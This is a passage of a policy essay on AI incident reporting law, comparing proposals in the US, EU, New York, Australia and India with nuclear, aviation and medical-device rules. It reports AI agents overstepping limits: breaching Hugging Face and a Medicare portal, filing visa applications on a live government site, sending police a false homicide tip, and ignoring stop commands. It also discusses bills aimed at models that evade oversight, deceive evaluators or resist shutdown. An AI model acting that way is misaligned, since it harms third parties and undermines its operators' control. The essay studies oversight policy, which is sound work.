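The argument also fits overrides better than refusals. When a robot arm refuses to move because a worker's hand is in the way, its protection has worked. Reporting refusals therefore needs a different justification. Frequent refusals might show, for example, that supervisors keep giving dangerous orders, or that the arm stops so often that workers will look for a way to disable it. These are better reasons to track the total number of refusals than to file a report on each one.

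### What supporters ask for

The main proposals would make only near misses or particular kinds of behaviour reportable, not every override and refusal. They mostly concern general-purpose models, not robots and cars.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on September 18, 2026. His main example is the Hugging Face breach, which California officials said fell below the state's reporting threshold. The EU received a report, but its law does not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons routinely. Kara notes that the public has learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents broke into, and the AI firms' own disclosures.

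Kara makes seven recommendations. Two would extend mandatory reporting, the first to near misses and the second to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second would settle the argument over whether the Hugging Face breach falls outside European law because it began in a test. Three more would help establish what happened: independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable attribution of agents, and rules on which data developers must preserve. He would also pilot safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Finally, he would require developers to plan how to fix a failure, and have somebody check that they did so and that the rest of the industry learned from it.

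A near-miss rule differs somewhat from a rule about overrides. Wei and Heim distinguish a near miss, which is an event, from a hazard, which is a condition of the system. Whether the hospital robot's failed stop was a near miss or a hazard is debatable, because the robot could have hit someone but nobody was there. A rule triggered by the override avoids this question, because it requires only that the nurse pressed the button and the robot kept going. A near-miss rule, however, would cover many dangerous events that involve no instruction.

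Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made an earlier case for mandatory reports in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). They complained that the United States had no concerted effort to document AI incidents and learn from them, and proposed a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. A later CSET publication lists what a mandatory report should contain, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues point out that Dixon and Frase count near misses as incidents. Dixon and Frase's position is therefore more demanding than that of Caroline Jeanmarie, who would leave near misses to voluntary reporting.

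Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency that could investigate what the reporter did not know when filing. This would help with overrides. For example, Waymo's recall notice left the cause of the construction-zone incidents open, and a form would not have supplied it. A form for overrides would still need details that a list built around harm may leave out, such as what the person told the system to do and whether the system registered the instruction.

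*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes a different criticism of current law, objecting that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes each incident involves one system and one occurrence. Pricing algorithms in the German fuel market reacted to one another, and prices rose without explicit coordination. Automated trading systems interacted in a similar way in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, and nearly a trillion dollars of market value vanished within minutes. Each program in such a case may be working as intended, so it is hard to say which provider has a malfunction to report. The paper calls for the guidance to cover interactions between systems and harm that accumulates over many occurrences, and for confidential channels for whistleblowers, users and researchers.

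This is a reasonable criticism of a test for a single malfunction, though the draft does accept indirect causes. But it gives little support to reporting overrides, because the pricing algorithms had not disobeyed anyone. Anthropic's model Claude was also following instructions in another of their examples, a cyberattack in which a state-linked group divided the work into innocuous-looking tasks. For cases like these, a broader definition of harm or a duty to report patterns would help more than a duty to report disobedience.

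### Safety rules that do not wait for harm

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI development with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life-sciences research as "security-critical" sectors and argues that the law should require an AI incident regime. The comparison is useful because nuclear power and aviation already require reports of events that hurt nobody.

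American nuclear power reactors have a protection system that shuts the reactor down when instruments show it nearing a safety limit. Under 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73, the federal rules on event reports, the plant must report an automatic shutdown even if everything went as intended and no radiation escaped. Similar requirements apply to other safety systems, such as emergency core cooling. The plant need not report an activation that is part of a pre-planned sequence, such as a test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been revising its regulations under an executive order of May 2025, so some details may have changed.

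In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. Regulation 2015/1018 lists these occurrences, including the activation of flight envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft from stalling or otherwise leaving the range in which it can fly safely. On some airliners, the software will not carry out a pilot's command that would stall the wing, so European law can make a refusal reportable even when the software is designed to refuse.

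Under the American rules on medical devices, 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer must report a malfunction if the device, or a similar device it sells, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if the malfunction happened again. If the arm of a surgical robot kept moving after the surgeon had stopped it, the manufacturer would probably have to report this even though the patient was unharmed. The manufacturer has to consider what the fault could do next time, so whether it must report depends much less on luck. But it relies on the hospital to tell it about the malfunction, and hospitals are required to report only deaths and serious injuries. The malfunction requirement generally does not cover refusals that a device was designed to make, because a device that performs as intended has not malfunctioned.

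| Rules | Reportable without injury | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Unplanned actuation of the reactor protection system or another listed safety system | 4 hours if the protection system acts while the reactor is running, generally 8 for other systems; a written report within 60 days |
| EU aviation | Listed occurrences that may pose a significant risk | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the organisation |
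| US medical devices | Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred | 30 days for the manufacturer, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm |

The deadlines seem to reflect how much judgement it takes to decide whether an event is reportable. Operators at a nuclear plant know at once that the reactor has shut down, so they can telephone the regulator within hours. A device manufacturer may first have to examine a returned part and estimate what would happen if the fault recurred.

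None of these triggers requires the reporter to know why the machine acted as it did, which is the feature most worth copying for AI. After the May 8 crash, Waymo could have established from its recordings that an officer had told the car to stop and that it had moved off without being released. The investigation could have determined later whether this was a failure of perception or of priorities.

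Rules on automated driving are more mixed. NHTSA's order requires reports only after a crash, while California has also collected reports of disengagements, when a test driver or the software ends automated driving. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles and the United Nations guidance on monitoring automated vehicles in service both list occurrences that need not involve a collision. The UN list appears to include cases in which the system prevented a takeover because conditions were unsafe. If so, manufacturers would be reporting at least one kind of designed refusal. A House bill posted on Congress.wiki defines a type of event that an automated driving system causes "other than a collision", which suggests that some US legislators are also interested in events other than crashes.

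### The clause that New York dropped

New York nearly required developers to report unrequested behaviour by their models. An early print of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a "safety incident" to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The definition also covered critical failure of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use of a model, and the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unrequested behaviour among the reporting triggers in the Act before it was amended.

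Taken alone, the clause would have been far too broad, because software agents constantly do things that no user has specifically requested, such as opening a file or retrying a failed search. The early print therefore also required the event to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues correctly describe the earlier version as tied to these thresholds, but a developer would have had to report evidence of increased risk even if no such harm had occurred.

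A model that ignored a command to stop would probably have met the first condition. Meeting the second would have depended on what the model was doing at the time. An agent that kept booking meeting rooms would not have qualified, but one that kept probing a power company's network might have. It is arguable whether the Hugging Face breach would have qualified, but the case for reporting it would have been stronger under this text than under the one that replaced it.

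Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite much of it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. She and the Act's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text but kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

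The new definition of a critical safety incident is the same as California's. Unrequested behaviour is no longer a trigger, and neither is a failure of controls by itself. Deceiving the developer is the only remaining trigger that does not depend on harm.

The clause's removal is weak evidence that New York considered reporting of overrides and rejected it. Hochul's complaint about specificity fits the clause well, since a developer could hardly have known which unrequested actions to report. But her memorandum was about the whole bill, and New York may have dropped the clause simply because California's law had nothing like it. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature used almost the same words as the clause, including the condition about increased risk.

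Some information about harmless events may still reach the state. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of the amended Act that takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Members of the public will also be able to report critical safety incidents. An employee who saw a model evade its controls could report it this way only if the event met the statutory definition, and the state office is not required to review public reports.

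### The federal bill on evading oversight

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go much further. Developers of the models it covers would have seven days to report behaviour in which a model is "attempting to evade human oversight", deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or modification, or obtain unauthorised access. They would also have to report any other behaviour that undermines operators' ability to control the model reliably. These requirements would include failed attempts and behaviour that hurt nobody. The bill would cover models that the Secretary of Commerce decides could pose significant risks to national security or public safety.

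The exemption for tests applies only if the behaviour came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would do something similar once deployed. A company therefore could not withhold a worrying result merely because the test was designed to produce it. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable, because the models gained access to a real company's systems, which no evaluation had authorised.

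The bill also has an unusual near-miss clause. A developer would have to report when one of the listed events was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen only because of something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards. The clause covers an attack that failed because the user lacked the skill to finish it, but not one that a safeguard stopped. This is a sensible way to distinguish safeguards that worked from luck. An attempt by the model itself, however, would be reportable under the main list even if a safeguard stopped it.

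The word "attempting" is hard to apply. Of the four causes of non-compliance, it best fits the case where the system registers an instruction and continues its task anyway. It does not fit a robot with a jammed stop button or a car that fails to see an officer. Even with a language model, a company would have to infer what the model was trying to do, and it might reasonably prefer the less embarrassing interpretation. A trigger that described only the action, such as continuing to run after a valid shutdown command, would be easier to apply.

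Developers would also have to report certain dangerous capabilities, including ones that could materially help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, whether or not the model had misbehaved.

In return, the bill strongly protects reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. The government could still use it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty itself, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. A plaintiff who found the same facts independently could still sue. This answers much of Adam Thierer's worry about litigation, but it restricts regulators considerably. A regulator could learn of a pattern of ignored commands and then have to argue that the risk was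 serious enough before it could act on the information.

The office of Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who sponsors the bill, argues in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States has had no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong. Moran calls the bill a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. He introduced it on June 25, 2026, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*, two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, joined as cosponsors in August, and the bill has had no roll-call votes.

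Even if Congress passed it, the bill would do little for most safety-critical deployments, because it applies only to developers of powerful models.

### Australia's promise

Australia has announced the broadest reporting duty. On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said his government had accepted every recommendation of a review it ordered after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal. He said these included mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents", according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. He also promised a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties.

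Albanese's reasoning resembles the general case for an event trigger. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes him as saying that the breach's direct implications were minor, but that it was still serious and there might be more serious implications in other areas. It makes little sense for a government that takes this view to require reports only after serious harm.

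It is less clear what the government has committed to. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, reports that the review recommended that the government *consider* mandatory reporting. Accepting that recommendation would not by itself require anyone to report incidents. Albanese went further, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a duty to report immediately when models "go rogue". The government has not released the full review. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reports that the government is writing the legislation and plans to introduce it in 2027.

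Whether the bill covers overrides will depend largely on how it defines "misaligned behaviour". AI researchers generally use the phrase for a system that pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. A broad reading would cover most overrides that are not simple breakdowns, along with a great many trivial errors, while a narrow one might cover little beyond hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents. Their support does not obviously extend to overrides, which, unlike data breaches, may have no victim.

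### Would protective stops swamp the regulator?

The main objection is that this would produce too many reports. If every refusal were reportable, reports of protective stops alone would make it hard to find the few events that anyone needs to read about, and staff would learn to fill in the form without much thought.

Supporters can reply that nuclear regulators long ago addressed this problem by exempting planned actuations. A law on AI could similarly exempt designed refusals. Operators would then have to report a delivery robot that ignores its stop button, but not a robot arm that stops to avoid hitting someone's hand.

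This reply is right that a trigger can have exceptions, but the nuclear rule exempts only occasions that the staff planned, such as a scheduled test. A reactor protection system works as designed whenever it correctly shuts down a reactor, and the plant must still report the shutdown because something pushed the reactor towards its limit. A law that exempted every designed refusal would excuse a whole class of behaviour, which the nuclear rule does not do.

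Nuclear regulators can be strict because unplanned shutdowns are rare. An American reactor often runs for more than a year without one. Robot arms stop far more often, so a law for them probably needs the broader exemption. As a compromise, the law could require individual reports of undesigned overrides but only periodic totals for designed refusals. Regulators could then look into a sudden rise in the total without having to read about each stop.

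A problem with the broader exemption is that the provider decides which behaviour counts as designed. If Waymo had written in its documentation that a car may move off when it is blocking a bus, it could have called the school-bus violations designed behaviour and reported none of them. A nuclear plant has less freedom to do this because it must have planned the particular sequence beforehand. A law on AI could include a similar safeguard by exempting a behaviour only if it was lawful and the provider had described it to the regulator before the event.

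## The view that voluntary reporting and existing regulators are enough

People who oppose a new reporting duty for AI often start from the problem that the company usually decides whether an event must be reported. However carefully the law is drafted, a company that fears the consequences can decide that an event doesn't qualify. Opponents argue that people describe their own mistakes fully only when it is safe to do so, and that a legal duty would produce thin reports written by lawyers. They also argue that cars, aircraft, medical devices and power plants already have expert regulators, whose work an AI-specific duty would duplicate. Someone could accept only the second argument, and think that the Food and Drug Administration should compel reports about surgical robots but that no AI law is needed.

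### How NASA handles a pilot's report

The best evidence for the first argument is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own errors, but many were reluctant to admit them to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over handling the reports in 1976.

Suppose a pilot mishears a controller and climbs above her assigned altitude, with no other aircraft nearby. She describes the event on a NASA form, which has a separate strip for her name and contact details.

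Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, first read the report to see whether it belongs in the system. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and if it describes a crime, to the FAA and the Justice Department. In both cases the report includes the name of the person who filed it. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading runway sign, NASA removes the identifying details and sends out an alert.

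Otherwise, an analyst may call the person who filed the report to ask what happened. NASA then stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to her and keeps no copy, so it can no longer identify her. The analysts remove other identifying details before entering the report in a public database.

The returned strip is also her proof that she filed. If the FAA learns of the altitude error from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule. But under its Advisory Circular 00-46, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years, and she must have filed within ten days. A separate regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using the report itself against her unless it concerns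 an accident or a crime.

NASA has received more than two million voluntary aviation safety reports since 1976, with roughly 100,000 a year recently. Many describe misunderstandings that caused no damage and that no inspector would have found. The FAA probably could not get the same accounts by threatening to fine pilots who kept quiet.

### What the system needs around it

The ASRS, however, was meant to supplement compulsory reporting. Under 49 CFR Part 830, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident and of certain serious incidents, including a flight-control malfunction, even if nobody was hurt. Airlines must also report many mechanical failures to the FAA. So if an American airliner's flight-control software pushed the nose down against the pilot's commands, the airline would have to report it. The pilot's confidential ASRS report would add to what investigators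 already knew.

Denmark's aviation law both made reports compulsory and protected the people who filed them, so the record doesn't rule out compelling candour by law. The evidence from NASA supports protecting reporters much more strongly than it supports letting them decide whether to report.

The pilot also gains something from filing because the FAA might have caught her anyway. Under most current law, a company whose robot harmlessly ignores a stop button breaks no rule by staying silent, so immunity from fines would be worth little to it. The company mostly fears bad publicity and the lawsuits that worried Thierer, and a promise like the FAA's would not protect it from those lawsuits. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that a candid report may show what the company's engineers knew and when.

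Reports are also harder to anonymize for AI than for aviation. Thousands of flights resemble one another, but a report about a driverless taxi in San Francisco would point to Waymo or one of very few other companies. The reporting system might still protect an engineer by hiding who wrote the report. This suggests that confidential reporting could work better for the staff of AI companies and hospitals than for the organizations themselves.

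### Washington's attempt without a new law

In late September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the one-page document commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", with internal evaluations, an outside auditor and reviews by each company's board. CBS News does not list incident reporting among the commitments. President Trump called these voluntary standards "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce them.

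Reporting became more prominent within days. Anthropic told the government in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's live website, one in May and the rest in August. The model was supposed to use a practice copy of the form. The department processed none of the applications.

Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, responded that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, citing Axios,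 notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

Such a statement doesn't create a legal duty. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the task force is to work under existing authorities and treat industry as the main manager of risk. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Either agency would need to find an existing law that a company had broken.

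The task force first met on October 15 and assigned Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead, to design a process for companies to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Two days later, Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had announced no such requirement by mid-November. The task force's 120 days run out in February 2027.

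By November the emphasis had moved from threats to reassurance. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that members discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, adds that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents over the next 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

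It matters which account is right, because a hospital that loses patient records to an AI agent is the victim of a problem that originates with the agent's developer. Relief for the hospital would not make the developer more candid.

The arrangement also lacks the separation from enforcers that made pilots trust NASA. Michael's committee on reporting belongs to the same task force as a law enforcement committee led by the chairman of the FTC. A company that reports to Michael's committee has good reason to worry about the enforcement committee. A request that agencies be lenient for a year is much weaker protection than a regulation that forbids the FAA to use a report.

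Voluntary disclosure has often been slow. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July, but Anthropic didn't detect this until late September, and the police learned of it in early October. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later. These delays are weak evidence against protected reporting, because the United States has not yet offered it to these companies, but better evidence against continuing to rely on goodwill and unspecified threats.

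### The incident practices of October 2026

The day after the task force's first meeting, three federal agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA handles intelligence and the security of government systems, and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly meant for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too.

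The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies have therefore written an event trigger much like the one supporters of mandatory reporting want, but it does not impose any duty.

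The definition covers many overrides. An agent that kept operating a valve after an engineer told it to stop would probably qualify, since the document gives the unauthorized manipulation of physical actuators (devices such as motors and valves that software can control) as an example. A refusal would usually not qualify, because an agent that does nothing has taken no action. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. The engineer would see the valve keep operating whether or not an attacker had caused it, so someone would have to investigate before knowing whether it was a control incident.

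A robot can fall outside this document's definition of an "agent". An agent normally contains a generative model, and a hospital delivery robot that navigates with older software may not. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering further guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which might fit such a robot better.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes reporting practices under which a company should first notify anyone whose systems its agent compromised and make any reports the law already requires. It should then voluntarily share incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. Like NASA, NIST has no power to punish. But the practices give the company no immunity, and a lawyer would want to know what happens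 if the FTC asks NIST for the company's report.

The practices could still acquire some legal weight. The National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. A plaintiff could then cite a company's failure to follow them.

### India separates reporting from blame

India has come closer to stating NASA's principle as policy for AI. A government subcommittee's report, released for consultation in January 2025, proposed a national database of AI incidents that would focus on reducing harm and offer confidentiality to those who report. It advised against starting the database as a tool for penalising them. The IT ministry's AI Governance Guidelines, published that November, kept the proposed database and relied mainly on voluntary measures and existing law.

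But India also has compulsory reporting. Since 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required organizations to report listed incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. An override with no attacker behind it would generally fall outside that list, so reporting it would be voluntary. There is little evidence yet from India about how many companies will report when they don't have to.

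| Measure | What companies should do | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal and external audits, board reviews | No |
| Super Intelligence Force's statement | Disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm | No new duty; no stated penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Notify affected parties, share incidents and near misses | No, but other laws may require some of the same reports |
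| India's AI incident database | Report AI failures voluntarily | No |
| India's CERT-In directions | Report listed cyber incidents within six hours | Yes |

### The regulators who already know the machines

The second argument is that existing regulators can handle these incidents, and it does not depend on trusting companies. A nuclear plant must report an unplanned reactor shutdown whether a worn relay or a neural network caused it. The regulator's staff understand shutdowns and can inspect the plant the next morning. A new AI office would have to ask them for help. Existing regulators can also act on what they learn, as California's did with its freeway ban. A second reporting duty would duplicate filings without necessarily adding another competent reviewer.

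Many governments already work this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and incidents had to be reported through channels built for other purposes. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

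Schwab and colleagues do not present this as a success. Reporting obligations exist only where older rules happen to apply, and they usually fall on the company that uses a system, seldom on the one that built the model. Existing regulators can be enough only if somebody checks what their rules leave out.

### Where sector law stops

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates American warehouses, but it mostly hears about injuries. Under 29 CFR 1904.39, an employer must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and a work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. If a robotic forklift keeps moving after someone presses its stop button but misses a worker, the employer has nothing to report. If it severs the worker's finger, the employer must report the injury but may know nothing about the software, and the rule doesn't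 require the forklift's manufacturer to report anything.

Delivery robots on pavements are covered even less. NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies to motor vehicles, and a small delivery robot is generally not one. OSHA's rule protects workers, so it does not cover a pedestrian whom a robot knocks over. State laws and city permits may require a report, but they vary. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can require a manufacturer to report a dangerous defect within 24 hours, even if no one has been hurt, but this applies to consumer products, so it would suit a robot sold for home use much better than one that a delivery company operates.

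Suppose a chemical plant lets a general-purpose model adjust its valves, and the model continues after an operator orders it to stop. OSHA's process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies if the plant holds enough of certain dangerous chemicals. The plant must then begin an investigation within 48 hours if the incident could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release, and it must keep the findings for five years. The standard does not require the plant to send the findings to OSHA or to the model's provider. Other plants, and perhaps a hospital, may be running the same model, each under a different regulator, and none of these regulators would see a pattern of incidents across the sites.

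Some of these gaps could be closed without an AI law. British workplace law already makes employers report listed "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of lifting equipment, even when nobody is hurt. Legislators could extend the list to powered machinery that keeps moving after a valid stop command, whether or not it uses AI. This small change would cover the forklift case. It would help less in the chemical plant case, because a workplace inspector may have no authority over a model provider in another country.

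### Hybrid reporting

Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, partly because voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET also proposes a "federated" design, in which one national authority sets minimum requirements and individual agencies adapt them. The FDA would keep its expertise, but its reports would share enough fields with OSHA's for someone to notice the same model failing in both agencies' areas.

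The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published in June 2025, proposes requiring developers to report adverse events and letting users report them voluntarily. SB 53 partly follows this proposal by requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers.

Under either a mandatory or a voluntary scheme, a nurse whose robot rolled past her could report it herself. She would not know which software release it was running, but a regulator with forty such reports would know where to look. Accepting these reports answers the objection that mandatory reports come only from people with something to hide, and the objection that voluntary reports leave out the worst cases.

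Designers of a hybrid system still have to decide which overrides must be reported, and they have to keep the mandatory part from discouraging voluntary reports. If the same agency receives both kinds of report and can impose fines, a nurse's employer may discourage her from reporting. NASA handles this by sorting reports at the first reading. It sends accident reports to investigators with the pilot's name attached, but doesn't do this for ordinary mistakes. Pilots can usually tell in advance which kind of report they are filing, but an engineer reporting an AI system that ignored a command might not know until the investigation was over.

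## Whether harmless overrides warn of later accidents

A rule that makes harmless overrides reportable is worthwhile only if some of them come from the same faults that later hurt people. If overrides and injuries usually have unrelated causes, most of the reports will not help the regulator prevent injuries. AI systems have too short a record to settle this, but aircraft automation has acted against pilots for decades, and investigators have reconstructed several of those flights almost second by second.

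None of these aircraft used machine learning. Their flight-control computers followed fixed rules written by engineers and always responded the same way to the same sensor readings. The flights therefore don't show how often a learned system will go against a command, or how easily anyone could find out why. But in both cases, software with authority over the controls acts on false information while a person tries to stop it, and every other machine of that type runs the same software.

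### Lufthansa 1829

On November 5, 2014, an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. Three vanes on the outside of an A321 measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls. To prevent this, a feature called alpha protection lowers the nose when the measured angle passes a threshold and limits how far the pilot can raise it again.

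According to the interim report of Germany's air accident investigator, BFU (2015), two of the three vanes froze in place within ten minutes of take-off. This had no effect at first, because the angle they showed was below the threshold. But the threshold falls as the aircraft speeds up, and sixteen minutes into the flight it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen value of 4.5 that the computers were using. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection took over and pushed the nose down. Normally this would have reduced the measured angle and ended the command, but the frozen vanes could not register the change.

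The co-pilot pulled his stick back, up to three quarters of the way, but the aircraft kept descending, eventually at 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds he told the commander that the aircraft was hardly responding. The commander took over, pulled the stick all the way back, and levelled off about 4,000 feet below where the descent had begun. Meanwhile, the computers had compared the three vanes and rejected the only one still working, because it disagreed with the other two.

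The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. For most of the next hour the commander held the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level, while the crew exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. The technicians looked at data from the aircraft and suggested that two vanes might have frozen. The crew then switched off one of the air data units, which disabled the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. It landed with no injuries or damage.

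The dates of what followed come from the German investigators, the EU aviation safety agency's (EASA's) *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015).

| Date | Days after the flight | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 8, 2014 | 33 | Airbus sends airlines an emergency procedure |
| December 9, 2014 | 34 | EASA issues an emergency directive that makes the procedure compulsory |
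| December 10, 2014 | 35 | FAA sends its own emergency directive to US operators |
| December 11, 2014 | 36 | The European directive takes effect, and airlines must comply before each aircraft's next flight |
| May 22, 2015 | 198 | EASA orders airlines to replace the type of sensor involved |

The European agency had concluded that, in the worst case, even pulling the stick all the way back would not stop the descent. The American directive covered 953 aircraft, at an estimated cost of $85 each. An override that hurt nobody led to a cheap precaution across the whole fleet in 34 days, which is roughly what supporters of an event trigger hope for.

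The absence of a later crash doesn't prove that the report prevented one. Perhaps no other crew would have met the same combination of frozen vanes and rising speed, or the next crew to meet it would have coped too. When regulators act on a warning and no accident follows, the evidence is the same whether or not they needed to act.

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) describes an earlier warning, in which all the vanes on an Airbus A330 stuck during a climb and triggered the same protection. The suspected cause was a cone-shaped plate at the base of the vanes. The agency ordered an emergency procedure for A320-family aircraft with such plates, and told airlines to remove it from the manual once they had fitted flat ones. This left the more general weakness in place, because the software would still accept readings from two frozen vanes if they agreed. The case shows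 that a regulator can draw too narrow a lesson from a good warning.

Stuck vanes had already contributed to a fatal accident. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organization, an A320 crashed off Perpignan in 2008, killing all seven people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors, and the crew, unaware of this, lost control while testing the aircraft at low speed and low altitude. The circumstances were quite different from Lufthansa's, but this fatal accident happened before the harmless events.

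The FAA says the aircraft pitched down "per design". The protection worked as its makers intended, but it was acting on false data. This matters for drafting AI rules because a law that exempted all designed behaviour might have exempted this flight.

### The Lion Air crew who landed safely

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flight that left Denpasar for Jakarta on the evening of October 28, 2018, with 182 passengers. Engineers had just replaced the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor, and the new one was giving false readings.

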